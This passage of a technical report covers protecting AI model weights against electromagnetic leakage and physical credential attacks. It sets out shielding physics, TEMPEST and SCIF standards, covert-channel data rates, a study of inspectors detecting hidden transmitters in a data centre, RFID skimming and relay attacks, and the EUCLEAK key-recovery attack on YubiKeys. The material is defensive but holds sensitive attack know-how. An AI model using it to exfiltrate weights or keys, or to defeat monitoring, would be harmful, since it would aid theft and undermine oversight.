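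R = 20 · log10(Z_air / 4Z_metal) = 20 · log10(377 / 0.072) ≈ 74 dB

The metal absorbs the part of the wave that gets in, turning it into heat. The field shrinks by a factor of 2.72 (the number e) over each skin depth δ, which is a loss of 8.7 dB:

δ = √(ρ / (π · f · μ))

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f the frequency and μ the permeability, which measures how strongly the metal responds to a magnetic field. Copper's skin depth is about 2.1 mm at 1 kHz, 18 µm at 13.56 MHz and 1.3 µm at 2.5 GHz. Because skin depth shrinks as frequency rises, a thin foil sleeve can protect a contactless badge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that a millimetre of mild steel is about 140 skin depths thick at 800 MHz. This gives about 1,200 dB of attenuation, so nothing measurable gets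 through the metal itself.

Low-frequency magnetic fields are harder to block. Close to a loop of current, the field is mostly magnetic, and its impedance is only about 0.002 ohms at 1 kHz and 30 cm from the source. That is not much higher than the impedance of steel, so a steel wall reflects less than 2 dB. Shielding against these fields comes mainly from absorption, which increases with the wall's thickness and the square root of its permeability, according to a US military handbook on shielded rooms that Integrated Publishing reproduces online. At low frequencies, sheet steel has over 200 times the permeability of copper, so a millimetre of steel absorbs about 20 dB at 1 kHz, compared with about 4 dB for copper.

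### Gaps decide the result

At radio frequencies the wall is so good that its openings determine how well the enclosure works. A gap interrupts the currents that flow in the wall, and the edges of the gap then radiate like an antenna. For a single slot in a thin wall, engineers estimate

SE = 20 · log10(λ / 2L)

where λ is the wavelength and L the slot's longest dimension. At 2,565 MHz, the clock frequency of the graphics card in *Kraken*, the wavelength is 11.7 cm, so a 1 cm slot leaves the whole enclosure with only about 15 dB. The attacker then needs about 34 times as many traces, instead of ten billion times as many. The table applies the formula to other sizes.

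| Longest dimension of the slot | 13.56 MHz | 800 MHz | 2,565 MHz | 10 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 81 dB | 45 dB | 35 dB | 24 dB |
| 1 cm | 61 dB | 25 dB | 15 dB | 4 dB |
| 10 cm | 41 dB | 5 dB | none | none |

The leakage through a slot depends mainly on its length and hardly at all on its width. A 10 cm strip of paint that keeps a door from touching its frame creates a 10 cm slot, even if the gap is thinner than a hair.

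A leaky metal box, such as an ordinary computer case, provides little shielding. BitJabber, a covert channel that Zhan and colleagues presented in 2020, makes a computer's memory clock radiate data at about 800 MHz. According to MIRI, a receiver could pick up the signal from about 3 metres when the computer had a standard metal case and from more than 8 metres when the case had a tempered-glass panel. If the field strength halves with each doubling of distance, the metal case weakened the signal by only about 9 dB more than the case with the glass panel.

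Builders of shielded rooms have a remedy for each kind of opening. NAVFAC's *TEMPEST Demountable Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a model specification from the US Navy's engineering command, gives typical ones for rooms that workers bolt together:

- For seams, steel channels clamp the panels together with at least 16 mm of overlap and a screw every 75 to 100 mm. Continuous pressure between bare metal surfaces closes the gap between the screws.
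- For doors, rows of springy copper-beryllium fingers press against the frame all the way round.
- For air, a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes replaces the open vent.

Honeycomb vents work because a radio wave fades quickly in a metal tube much narrower than its wavelength. At frequencies well below the lowest the tube can carry, the wave loses about 32 dB for every tube diameter of length. NAVFAC requires tubes at least five diameters long, which gives about 160 dB per tube. A 1 cm hole in thin sheet metal weakens a 2,565 MHz signal by 15 dB, but extending the hole into a 5 cm tube blocks nearly all of the signal and still lets air through. A wire through the tube would carry the signal out, so NAVFAC bans all conductors from these tubes, including the metal strengthening in some fibre-optic cables.

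### Cables, pipes and cooling water

A chip's pulses of current radiate and also travel back along the power supply, so an attacker with access to the power line outside the room can look for them there. Any other wire that crosses the wall can also pick up radiation inside the room and radiate it again outside. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, an article in the engineering trade magazine *In Compliance*, describes secure facilities that filtered every power line but left data cables unfiltered because they came in through the floor. Optical fibre avoids this problem because glass does not conduct electricity.

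A power filter consists mainly of coils in series with the line and capacitors between the line and the enclosure. The coils resist fast changes in current, and the capacitors divert those that remain into the enclosure, while the 50 or 60 Hz mains current passes through. Engineers rate the filter by its insertion loss, the drop in signal from adding it to the line. NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (NSA 94-106, 1994) requires an insertion loss of at least 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. The filter may drop the line voltage by no more than 2%, and its case may warm by no more than 25°C after ten hours at full load.

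No power-line filter can block everything above the mains frequency without wasting power, and MIRI notes that commercial TEMPEST filters typically let signals through into the kilohertz range. An attacker reading an accidental leak through such a filter loses the fine detail that could reveal weights but may still see how the machine's load changes from moment to moment, which may be enough for some attacks. ModelSpy recognised a network's layers from one value per tenth of a millisecond, which needs a bandwidth of only about 5 kHz. However, ModelSpy used radiation, and a leak through the power line would probably be harder to read because the server's power supply smooths the current first.

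Metal pipes are conductors too, so NAVFAC calls for every pipe, drain and duct to have a non-conducting section at least 15 cm long, starting within 5 cm of the outside of the shield. It applies the same rule to metal electrical conduits.

The water inside a cooling pipe still conducts electricity, though poorly, and MIRI argues that a sensitive receiver doesn't need much current. For a column of treated coolant 2 metres long and 1 square centimetre in cross-section, with a resistance of about 20 million ohms, MIRI estimates that a hidden transmitter applying a hundredth of a volt could send hundreds of kilobits a second. MIRI calls this an order-of-magnitude figure, and nobody seems to have tested it. Because the method requires a hidden transmitter, it is a concern about sabotaged hardware more than about leakage. MIRI's remedy is to let the water fall through air into a tank inside the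 enclosure, which breaks the column.

### What the official requirements cover

US rules treat the equipment, the room and the radio shield separately, and the names are easy to confuse.

*NSTISSAM TEMPEST2/95* (1995), the US government's guidance on designing and wiring secure facilities, applies only where a certified TEMPEST authority decides that a site needs countermeasures. The authority may instead decide that distance from the site's fence is enough protection.

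ICD 705 is the US intelligence community's directive on secure rooms, known as SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). The detailed rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), which cover walls, locks, alarms and soundproofing. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* points out that the specifications set no figure for radio attenuation and require foil in the walls only if the TEMPEST authority wants it. The standard design has no shielded floor, ceiling or doors.

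According to Strategic Solutions Unlimited's *What is TEMPEST?*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency issued a memo in 2022 requiring radio shielding in future SCIFs, then withdrew it. Adamo Security, a builder, reports that the Navy began requiring shielding material in its new and renovated SCIFs in July 2023.

NSA 94-106 sets numerical requirements for complete six-sided enclosures. Its figure of 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz applies to power filters, while the walls have different targets for different fields. Krieger Specialty Products' *Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielding Principles* (2015), a guide from a maker of shielded doors, lists the wall targets alongside those for NSA 73-2A, a weaker specification for foil-lined rooms. The table compares them with NAVFAC's default values and with a commercial product described in ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency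 Shielded Enclosure* (2026).

| Field and frequency | NSA 94-106 | NSA 73-2A (foil) | NAVFAC bolted room | ETS-Lindgren enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic, 1 kHz | 20 dB | 10 dB | no figure | 20 dB |
| Magnetic, 10 kHz | 56 dB | 20 dB | 20 dB | 56 dB (at 14 kHz) |
| Magnetic, 100 kHz | 90 dB | 30 dB | between 20 and 50 dB | 100 dB |
| Radio wave, 1 GHz | 100 dB | 50 dB | 60 dB | 110 dB |
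| Radio wave, 10 GHz | 100 dB | no figure | 60 dB | 100 dB |

In practice, ICD 705 rooms shield much less than NSA 94-106 rooms. In a comparison of one room of each type published in In Compliance Magazine, the ICD 705 room's shielding was worse by 55 dB or more on average and by up to 80 dB. That room exceeded the directive's requirements, with a shielded floor and ceiling, shielded doors, and filters on the power lines, but it also had windows, and its owner had asked for only 10 to 30 dB. The comparison covers only two buildings, and the frequencies matched between them differed slightly. A more general cause is the wall design, which puts the foil between two layers of drywall, so every screw that holds the outer layer goes through the foil.

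The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues combines these rules for AI. It specifies rooms built to a suitable subset of ICD 705, with radio shielding and power conditioning. Machines that handle the most sensitive models' weights also need shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106. The racks provide most of the protection against radio leakage, since ICD 705 guarantees so little. They also protect against a person who is allowed into the room but not into the rack.

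In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues do not settle whether the racks must meet the full NSA 94-106 figures or weaker ones. For the rooms, they cite TEMPEST/1-92, whose title describes laboratory tests of equipment, instead of the guidance for facilities. Companies would certify their own rooms, which the authors concede may give less assurance than a government inspection.

Ordinary data centres are further behind. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US policy institute, reviewed the most widely used security standards and found that they rarely recommend adequate control of emissions outside classified settings.

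### Fitting a shield around a working rack

Almost all the electricity an accelerator uses becomes heat, so a machine sealed in a steel box would overheat within minutes. Honeycomb vents let air through but slow the flow. NAVFAC limits the pressure loss across these vents to 5 pascals at an air speed of 3 metres a second, so a rack that needs more air needs more vent area, and every vent adds seams to the shield. Liquid cooling removes most of the heat without large vents, but its pipes have to pass through the shield.

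MIRI doubts that builders can easily achieve 100 dB of shielding around AI racks, which need airflow, heavy power cables and many optical links, and its own design aims for less. The concern is reasonable, but the draft SL5 Standard concentrates on requirements that companies have to plan years in advance, which leaves time to order racks designed for shielding. Shielding is easier when a manufacturer designs the rack, its cooling and its filters together than when someone encloses a finished rack.

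The fingers around a shielded door wear, bend and collect dirt, so NAVFAC tells designers to be wary of doors that makers have tested for fewer than 50,000 openings. In Compliance Magazine found no door on the market that provides both the soundproofing a SCIF normally needs and 100 dB of radio shielding. Builders can instead fit two doors, one behind the other. SCIFs also need high-security locks, which installers usually have to take apart to fit into a shielded door, and this voids the locks' security rating.

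Krieger Specialty Products puts new enclosures at more than 50 dB for foil, 100 dB for bolted panels and 120 dB for welded steel, but warns that all of them get worse with age. NSA requires a shield to keep its original performance for five years without anyone retightening the bolts. The only way to know whether it has is to measure again. In the NSA test, testers put a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other. They check the whole door frame and every duct, filter and accessible joint, and record the worst result as the result for the room. A data centre that adds cables or swaps pipes every few months would have to repeat this much more often than a conference room.

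Portable devices such as phones and robots can't be completely enclosed in metal because they have to communicate by radio. Manufacturers solder small metal covers over individual chips, mainly to stop interference, and these might make it harder for an antenna across the room to pick up the chips' signals. They do little against the device's owner, who can take them off.

Shielding a data centre does not stop an attacker who is already inside the shield. A technician who opens the rack can put a coil next to a chip or fit an interposer. A small recorder left inside can store its measurements until someone collects it, and the walls protect it from outside interference. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ban wireless devices from the rooms and require two authorised people to be present at all times. Shielding limits potential attackers to people who can get inside, so its effectiveness depends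 on controlling who can enter.

### How much a leak can carry

Even a good enclosure lets something out, so a defender needs to know how much harm the remainder could do. The Shannon–Hartley theorem sets the limit:

C = B · log2(1 + SNR)

C is the highest error-free data rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power.

Because the Shannon limit on data rate depends logarithmically on signal strength, the first decibels of shielding achieve little against a strong signal. For a signal 60 dB above the noise in a band 1 MHz wide, the limit is about 20 million bits a second, and a 20 dB shield lowers it only to 13 million. Once the signal is weaker than the noise, each further 20 dB divides the limit by about a hundred. The limit is 14,000 bits a second when the signal is 20 dB below the noise and 144 when it is 40 dB below. Holding this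 channel to 5,000 bits a second would take about 85 dB of shielding.

The slow magnetic fields that get through steel matter less than they seem to, because the theorem also limits how much data they can carry. A signal confined to frequencies below 1 kHz has a bandwidth under 1 kHz, so it can carry little data unless it is much stronger than the noise.

Published covert channels fit this pattern. BitJabber reached 300,000 bits a second at close range and 100,000 through a 15 cm concrete wall. ODINI, which varies the workload of a processor's cores to produce a magnetic signal, sent 40 bits a second out of a Faraday cage (a closed metal enclosure) to a receiver 1.5 metres away. MAGNETO sent 5 bits a second through a shielding bag at 12.5 cm. Guri and colleagues sent 1,000 bits a second along a power line by varying a processor's power use. MIRI collected these rates, and the table shows what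 they would mean for a thief.

| Channel | Bits per second | 256-bit key | 70 GB model | 1.56 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitJabber, close range | 300,000 | 0.001 seconds | 22 days | 1.3 years |
| BitJabber, through concrete | 100,000 | 0.003 seconds | 65 days | 4 years |
| Leak that MIRI would tolerate | 5,000 | 0.05 seconds | 3.5 years | 79 years |
| Power line, software only | 1,000 | 0.3 seconds | 18 years | 400 years |
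| ODINI, through a Faraday cage | 40 | 6 seconds | 440 years | 9,900 years |
| MAGNETO, through a shielding bag | 5 | 51 seconds | 3,500 years | 79,000 years |

The 70 GB model is MIRI's example, with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each. The larger file is the size that Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives for Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Kimi K3 already stores its weights in a four-bit format, so a thief could not shrink a file like it much further.

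Metal walls generally keep data in, but sound can carry it through them. MIRI cites Lawry and colleagues, who in 2013 used ultrasound to send 17 million bits a second through 63.5 mm of steel. They used coupling gel and pressed transducers against clean, flat metal on both sides, so a thief would need a device on each side of the wall. Air gaps and vibration mounts stop these signals, and a person looking for odd devices has a reasonable chance of finding the transducers.

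### Years for the weights, an instant for the key

At 5,000 bits a second, the 70 GB model takes three and a half years to extract. A thief's gain depends on how quickly equally good models become free. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), summarised by the news site HeadTopics, the engineer Sebastian Raschka compared models on a fixed index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

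In 93 days, a leak of 5,000 bits a second carries about 5 GB. That might be a model with 10 billion four-bit weights, which is far smaller than the leading models. If the gap stays near three months, someone who started copying the 70 GB model on its release day could download an equally capable one more than three years before the copy was complete.

The comparison has weak points. The gap describes average test scores, and a downloadable model with the same score may lack the ability that made the closed one dangerous. The gap also depends on companies continuing to publish their best weights. An attacker who wants to find flaws in one company's model to attack products that use it gains nothing from a different model of equal ability. The argument fails at BitJabber's close-range speed, at which leaking 70 GB takes only 22 days.

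The key for the same file leaks in a twentieth of a second, and even MAGNETO, at 5 bits a second, would leak it in under a minute. Stopping malicious software from sending out even one key in a year over the 1 MHz channel above would take more than 170 dB of shielding, far more than any enclosure in the table of requirements provides. The defence against this is to keep keys where software cannot read them.

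A shield does much better against accidental leakage of a key, because the attacker has no transmitter to help and has to combine many traces. Shielding multiplies the number needed, and if the owner changes the key before the attacker has enough, the traces are useless. The attacker also needs the encrypted file, which the slow rates in the table again make harder to steal. Thiergart and colleagues use the same arithmetic when they propose a hardware cap on the data that can leave the machines holding weights.

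### Containing a leak for less than 1% of the cluster's cost

The price in MIRI's study is so low because the shielding has to achieve much less than secrecy. The study is about a hypothetical international agreement that restricts what countries may do with AI chips. Inspectors would attach monitors to a data centre's network cables to check, for example, that nobody is training a forbidden model there. The monitors are useful only if data cannot leave any other way, and the country that owns the building might cheat by hiding transmitters in its own servers.

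The plan is to limit every hidden route to a few thousand bits a second, too slow for ordinary training spread across several groups of machines. With B = 1 GHz, holding the rate to 1,000 bits a second requires a signal 62 dB below the noise. The wall does not have to provide all 62 dB, because inspectors can raise the noise with a jammer, a transmitter that fills the same frequencies with random signals. TEMPEST practice also includes masking noise, according to a US military manual on SCIFs hosted by WBDG, an online building-design guide. MIRI adds a receiver to detect forbidden signals. Because the inspectors control the jammer, they can switch it off briefly to listen, or subtract its known signal from what the receiver picks up. MIRI reports that ordinary radios have removed 39 dB of their own jamming by subtraction. The receiver would probably detect a cheat who transmits strongly enough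 to overcome the jammer.

The example design puts thin sheet steel around a group of eight Nvidia racks. Cables, air and water pass through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. More steel stands between the racks, a jammer points at them, and the power cables have filters and added noise. Equipment at the boundary converts outgoing light signals to electrical ones and back, so no light from the owner's hardware leaves directly. MIRI estimates that the parts cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of eight racks at $4 million each.

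That estimate comes from a three-week study of published work, and nobody has built the design. The wide range reflects uncertainty about the power filters, which manufacturers now make mostly by hand. The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, which could cost far more than the parts. Taking apart ten racks in one inspection would disable or destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware, and ten racks may be too few to reveal tampering. MIRI gives the chance of finding at least one altered device as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the altered share and n the number checked, assuming each check detects any alteration. Ten checks would find an altered rack about 65% of the time if 10% of racks were altered, but less than 10% of the time if 1% were.

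The most important assumption is that the owner must avoid being caught. Cheating would break the agreement, so being caught even once would hurt the owner more than a small leak would help. Every additional sensor or surprise inspection makes cheating riskier, so the inspectors don't need any one layer to be perfect. MIRI points out that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where the attacker has to succeed only once.

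If a company discovers a week later that its weights were stolen, the thief still has the model. A foreign intelligence service may not mind if its victim finds an antenna after the weights have been copied. Sensors still help if they raise the alarm before the file is complete, which is plausible for a transfer that takes years but not for one that takes a twentieth of a second. Limiting a leak to a few thousand bits a second would be a success for MIRI's inspectors, but that rate is enough to leak every cryptographic key in the building.

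The company has an advantage over the inspectors because it wants its own hardware to emit as little as possible. Unless a supplier or an insider has planted something, the hardware contains no transmitter designed to defeat the shield, and the company can inspect any machine without asking permission. Much of MIRI's budget goes to resisting hidden devices. A company worried about accidental radiation could spend more of that money on tighter seams, better filters and regular measurements.

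## Contactless badges and security keys

Once a room is well shielded, an attacker has to get inside it, usually past a badge reader. Staff often log in to the machines with a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. Badges and security keys both hold short secrets, and people carry them out of the building every evening.

### How a card without a battery answers

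Many door badges, like bank cards and passports, follow the standard ISO 14443 and work at 13.56 MHz. They have no battery, so the reader powers them. It sends alternating current through a coil, creating a rapidly changing magnetic field. This field induces a voltage in the card's own coil, a few loops of wire inside the plastic. Diodes turn that voltage into a steady supply, and the chip starts up.

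The card replies by switching on and off a small electrical load connected to its coil. This changes the current in the coil, which slightly disturbs the reader's field, and the reader detects a tiny change in the voltage across its own coil. Kirschenbaum and Wool (2006), in *How to Build a Low-Cost, Extended-Range RFID Skimmer*, put this reply at 60 to 80 dB below the reader's signal.

The range is short because the field weakens quickly. Straight out from the centre of a circular loop, its strength is

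H = I · R² / (2 · (R² + z²)^(3/2))

where I is the current, R the loop's radius and z the distance. Take a loop with a radius of 20 cm. R² + z² is 0.05 square metres at a distance of 10 cm and 0.29 at 50 cm. Raised to the power 3/2, these become 0.0112 and 0.156, so the field at 50 cm is about 14 times weaker. To power the card there as well as at 10 cm, the reader needs 14 times the current, and therefore nearly 200 times the power.

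The reply weakens by the same factor of 14 on its way back, while the reader's own field is 14 times stronger, so the reply is about 200 times fainter relative to that field than it was at 10 cm. A reader powerful enough to activate a distant card may therefore still fail to detect its reply.

A larger coil can read from further away. For a given current, the field at a given distance is strongest when the coil's radius is about 1.4 times that distance, so the best loop for reaching 50 cm is 1.4 metres across, which is hard to hide in a bag. *Long-Range Over-a-Meter NFC* (Kharchevskii, Yusupov and colleagues, 2024) simulated square coils with sides of up to 5 metres. Larger coils kept more of their field at a distance until the wire was about a quarter of a wavelength long, or 5.5 metres. Beyond that, the currents in different parts of the wire fell out of step and partly cancelled. The paper's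 title refers to fields and currents, and the study did not try to read a card from over a metre away.

### Skimming and eavesdropping

An attacker can get data out of a card by skimming or eavesdropping. Skimming means powering the card with an unauthorised reader, for example while it is in someone's pocket. Eavesdropping means recording the radio signals while the card communicates with a genuine reader. The attacker can use the data for cloning or relaying. Cloning means building a device that passes for the card. Relaying means forwarding messages between the card and a distant genuine reader, so that a door opens while the badge's owner is somewhere else.

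Kirschenbaum and Wool built their skimmer with hobby tools for about $100. Its range was roughly four times the 6.5 cm of a commercial reader kit. Past a certain point, more power shortened the range, because distortion in the stronger signal masked the tag's reply. The skimmer's field also crashed a laboratory computer about a metre away.

Hancke (2011), in *Practical Eavesdropping and Skimming Attacks on High-Frequency RFID Tokens*, tried using one antenna to power the card and another to listen. The first could wake a card at 27 cm, but the second could not pick up its reply from there. Two antennas gave no more range than one, but they allowed an attacker with a fairly small antenna to stand 15 cm from the victim while an accomplice recorded the reply from 2 metres away.

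Habraken, Dolron and colleagues (2015), in *An RFID Skimming Gate Using Higher Harmonics*, read cards from further away by listening at three times the reader's frequency, where the card's reply also appears and the field that powers the card is much weaker. They put the two coils opposite each other like a shop's anti-theft gate. With the coils 70 cm apart, the gate could read a card almost anywhere between them. At 1 metre, it needed about four times the power and could read cards only in a 3 cm strip in the middle. Cards tilted by more than 50 degrees also quickly stopped responding.

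The table compares these skimming tests with the main eavesdropping tests.

| Test | Attack | Equipment | What counted as success | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirschenbaum and Wool | Skimming | Hobby-built reader, 40 cm loop | The reader read the card | 25 cm |
| Hancke | Skimming | Separate antennas for powering and listening | The reply matched the known data | About 20 cm |
| Habraken and colleagues | Skimming | Gate with coils 70 cm apart | The reader decoded the card's identifier | 10 to 60 cm from the powering coil |
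| Hancke | Eavesdropping | Homemade receiver, under £50 | Both sides of the exchange recovered | 60 cm |
| Hancke | Eavesdropping | Commercial laboratory receiver | Both sides of the exchange recovered | 2 to 3 m |
| Habraken and colleagues | Eavesdropping | Antenna made for radio astronomy | Both sides of the exchange recovered | 3.7 m |

Eavesdropping works from further away because the eavesdropper doesn't have to power the card. A chip needs a strong field to run, and *Beware of Pickpockets* (2023) gives the standard's range as 1.4 to 7.5 amperes per metre. A receiver only needs a signal it can distinguish from noise, which can be many times weaker. The genuine reader supplies the power from a few centimetres away, so the eavesdropper's antenna doesn't have to pick out the card's faint reply from its own transmission. *Radio Frequency Identification (RFID)*, a page from BSI, Germany's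 information security agency, notes that the common claim of a 10 or 15 cm maximum range applies to active communication.

An eavesdropper can often pick up the reader's signal from further away than the card's. In the most common version of the standard, the reader sends data by switching its field fully off and on, while the card changes the field by only about a tenth. Hancke could recover the reader's commands at 5 metres, the longest distance in the test. In another version, the reader also changes its field by only a tenth, and the card's replies carried further than the commands.

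Published eavesdropping distances vary widely. Hancke describes a 2006 test at NIST that reached 5 to 15 metres, depending on the card and how the antennas faced each other. The test counted a signal 6 dB above the noise as a success. *Theoretical Limits of ISO/IEC 14443 type A RFID Eavesdropping Attacks* calculated that previously published limits were too high. Engelhardt, Biebl and colleagues later reported 18 metres in *Extending ISO/IEC 14443 Type A Eavesdropping Range using Higher Harmonics* (2013).

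Habraken and colleagues attribute the 18-metre result to the cables attached to the reader, which had picked up the higher frequencies and radiated them again. Once the cables were properly shielded, the signal was undetectable. The range therefore depended more on the wiring than on the card, which matters for buildings because door readers have cables too. However, an eavesdropper has no repeated recordings to average, because a genuine exchange happens only once.

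### What an opaque sleeve protects

An electromagnetically opaque sleeve weakens the reader's field, and foil is thick enough to do this because the skin depth is so short at 13.56 MHz. The metal also shifts the card's resonant frequency, so the card picks up less power from an ordinary reader.

Lieberman, McNeely and colleagues (2012), in *Electromagnetically Opaque Shield Testing Program*, tested shielding sleeves for the US Defense Department. They replaced the card with a test coil and applied the strongest field the standard allows. The sleeves cut the voltage available to a chip from 6.2 volts to between 0.35 and 0.50 volts, a reduction of 22 to 25 dB. Retuning the reader to a higher frequency to compensate for the metal did not make a real card readable. Most of the sleeves also survived rough use, including 10,000 insertions, but they failed after three hours in a paint shaker with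 sand and water, which the testers call extremely severe.

A card that slipped more than about 5 mm out of its sleeve became readable again. The tests stayed within the standard's maximum field strength, which an attacker could exceed. Some people carry a "blocking card" instead of a sleeve, and *Beware of Pickpockets* describes a practical attack on those cards.

The US government's rules on sleeves have become less strict. NIST's *FIPS 201-3* (2022), which governs the identity cards of federal staff (PIV cards), says agencies "may" choose opaque holders or other technology to protect against unauthorised contactless reading. An older edition, quoted in SecureIDNews' *Electromagnetic sleeves protect contactless IDs, but is the eavesdropping threat real?*, told agencies to use a sleeve or some other technology.

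A sleeve protects a card only while the card is inside it. The owner has to take the card out at the door because the sleeve also blocks the field the genuine reader needs, and an eavesdropper can then record the exchange. Hancke makes the same point about passports with built-in shielding. Sleeves therefore defend against skimming in lifts and trains, but the exchange at the door needs cryptographic protection.

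### Stopping clones with a challenge

The weakest badges send only a fixed number, so anyone who reads it once can build a device that sends the same number. Earlier editions of the PIV rules allowed doors to accept a card after reading only its identifier. NIST rated this method as giving little or no assurance in 2013 and removed it in the 2022 edition.

Challenge-response authentication protects a card against an attacker who records its exchanges with a reader. The reader sends a fresh random number, and the card returns a value computed from that number and a secret key, which the reader then checks. A recording of one exchange is useless at the next because the random number will be different, and the card never transmits the key.

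This works only if the cipher and the key are strong. MIFARE Classic, a card for transport tickets and building access, relied on a secret cipher called Crypto1. Researchers reverse-engineered the cipher and published it in 2008, and others then found weaknesses that let an attacker recover a card's key within minutes. The early attacks needed a recording of a genuine exchange, but later ones needed only the card, so Hancke suggests that an attacker could combine the later attacks with skimming. Kirschenbaum and Wool describe a team at Johns Hopkins University that defeated the radio chips in car keys and bought petrol without the owners' consent.

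Electronic passports show how a predictable key can undermine a sound design. One protection scheme derives the key from the passport number, the expiry date and the holder's birthday. In theory this gives about 50 bits, but Hancke cites estimates that predictable numbers and dates could reduce it to 35 or 27. At a million guesses a second, trying every key would take just over two minutes for 27 bits and about nine and a half hours for 35. An eavesdropper can record the exchange and test guesses offline, whereas a skimmer would have to test each guess on the passport itself.

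Strong cryptography also shortens the skimmer's reach a little, because heavier calculations take more power. When Habraken and colleagues moved one programmable card away from their coil, RSA failed first, while simpler ciphers kept working until the card itself stopped.

### Stopping relays with the speed of light

Challenge-response authentication does not stop a relay attack. One attacker holds a reader near the victim's badge while another holds a fake card at the door, and their devices pass every message between the badge and the door's reader. The genuine card answers the genuine challenge correctly, so the door opens. Hancke carried out such a relay over 50 metres in *A Practical Relay Attack on ISO 14443 Proximity Cards*. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on payment cards, notes that researchers have also demonstrated relays against contactless bank cards.

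Distance bounding defeats relays by timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives t seconds after the challenge and the card takes p seconds to produce it, the card is at most

d = c · (t − p) / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. A relay over 50 metres adds at least a third of a microsecond to the round trip.

Ordinary cards communicate too slowly for a reader to detect a relay by timing the reply. At their usual 106,000 bits a second, one bit lasts 9.4 microseconds, in which light travels 2.8 km, so the relay's delay is shorter than a single bit. Calculating a cryptographic answer also takes far longer than the delay, and a small variation in the calculation time would hide it.

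Hancke and Markus Kuhn proposed a protocol in 2005 that does the slow computation before the timed exchange. The reader and the card use their shared key to compute two lists of random bits. The reader then sends single random bits, and the card immediately answers each with the next entry from the first or second list, depending on the bit it received. To reply in time, a relay attacker has to query the card before the reader's challenge arrives, and so has to guess the challenge. The guess is right half the time, which gives the attacker the correct reply. When it is wrong, the attacker has to guess the reply, which is right half the time. The attacker therefore has a three in four chance of passing each round, and about a one in a hundred million chance of passing all 64 rounds.

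Kirschenbaum and Wool note that this protocol requires ultra-wideband radio, which uses pulses of around a nanosecond. Light travels 30 cm in that time, so the reader can distinguish a card at the door from one in another building. The practical obstacle is that both the door and the badge need the extra radio.

### Stopping thieves with a PIN

A stolen badge passes every test described so far, because it has the right key and is at the door. *CADRE* (2026) points out that a contactless system may treat whoever holds the badge as its owner.

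A PIN or fingerprint adds something a card thief doesn't have. On a PIV card, entering the PIN unlocks other credentials stored on the chip. The card allows at most ten wrong tries in a row, so a thief who has to guess a random six-digit PIN succeeds about once in 100,000 thefts. A PIN also stops a relay, unless the attackers have watched the owner type it. Entering a PIN normally requires a reader with a keypad, which is more expensive. *CADRE* tries to avoid the keypad by marking digits on the card. The owner places a chosen digit against the reader's small coil, and the system works out from the radio signal which part of the card is there.

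NIST requires agencies to finish revoking a lost or stolen PIV card within 18 hours of learning about it, which limits the harm only if the owner notices the card is missing.

### EUCLEAK

In *EUCLEAK*, Thomas Roche (2024), of the French security company NinjaLab, recovered the private key from a YubiKey 5 Series security key by measuring the electromagnetic radiation of its chip. A hardware security key uses its private key to sign a challenge from each website. The private key is meant to stay on the chip, which was supposed to make it practically impossible to copy without the owner noticing. The chip in the YubiKey 5 Series, made by Yubico, was a secure element from the German company Infineon. Secure elements go through the strictest security evaluations available, and Roche notes that people often consider them inviolable.

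The weakness was in ECDSA, a common signature method. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number k and computes

s = k⁻¹ · (h + r · d) mod n

Here d is the private key, h is a digest of the message, r is a number derived from k, and n is a fixed public number. The term k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k modulo n. An observer can see s, h and r. Anyone who also learns k can rearrange the formula and calculate the private key:

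d = (s · k − h) · r⁻¹ mod n

Anyone who knows k can recover the private key from a single signature, as an example with small numbers shows. Let n be 11, the private key d be 3, k be 4, r be 5 and h be 2. The chip publishes s = 7. Someone who knows k computes 7 × 4 − 2 = 26 and multiplies by 9, because 5 × 9 is 1 modulo 11. The result is 234, which is 3 modulo 11, the private key.

Infineon's software found k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a chain of divisions with remainders whose length depends on the numbers. Inverting 4 modulo 11 takes three divisions, for example, and inverting 5 takes two. The time taken therefore depends on k, and it can be measured from the chip's radiation. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the cause as an inversion that does not run in constant time. This is the same kind of mistake as in the RSA example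 at the start of this report.

The attack requires the device in hand, expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill, so nobody can carry it out on a key in a passerby's pocket. The attacker also has to make the key produce signatures for the target account, which often means already knowing the password. NinjaLab advises people to keep using the affected keys because they still stop phishing, which is their main purpose.

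The flaw affects YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7.0. Yubico replaced Infineon's cryptographic code with its own in newer firmware, according to Biometric Update's *Side channel vulnerability found in legacy YubiKey firmware*. But owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so the older devices stay vulnerable until replaced.

Roche says that every Infineon security chip running the same code is vulnerable, including TPMs, the chips that hold a computer's own keys. Passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars may also use such chips, but NinjaLab had not tested any of these products. In late 2024, a client asked the security company NCC Group to duplicate the attack. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes that work.

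### What a stolen credential is worth to someone after weights

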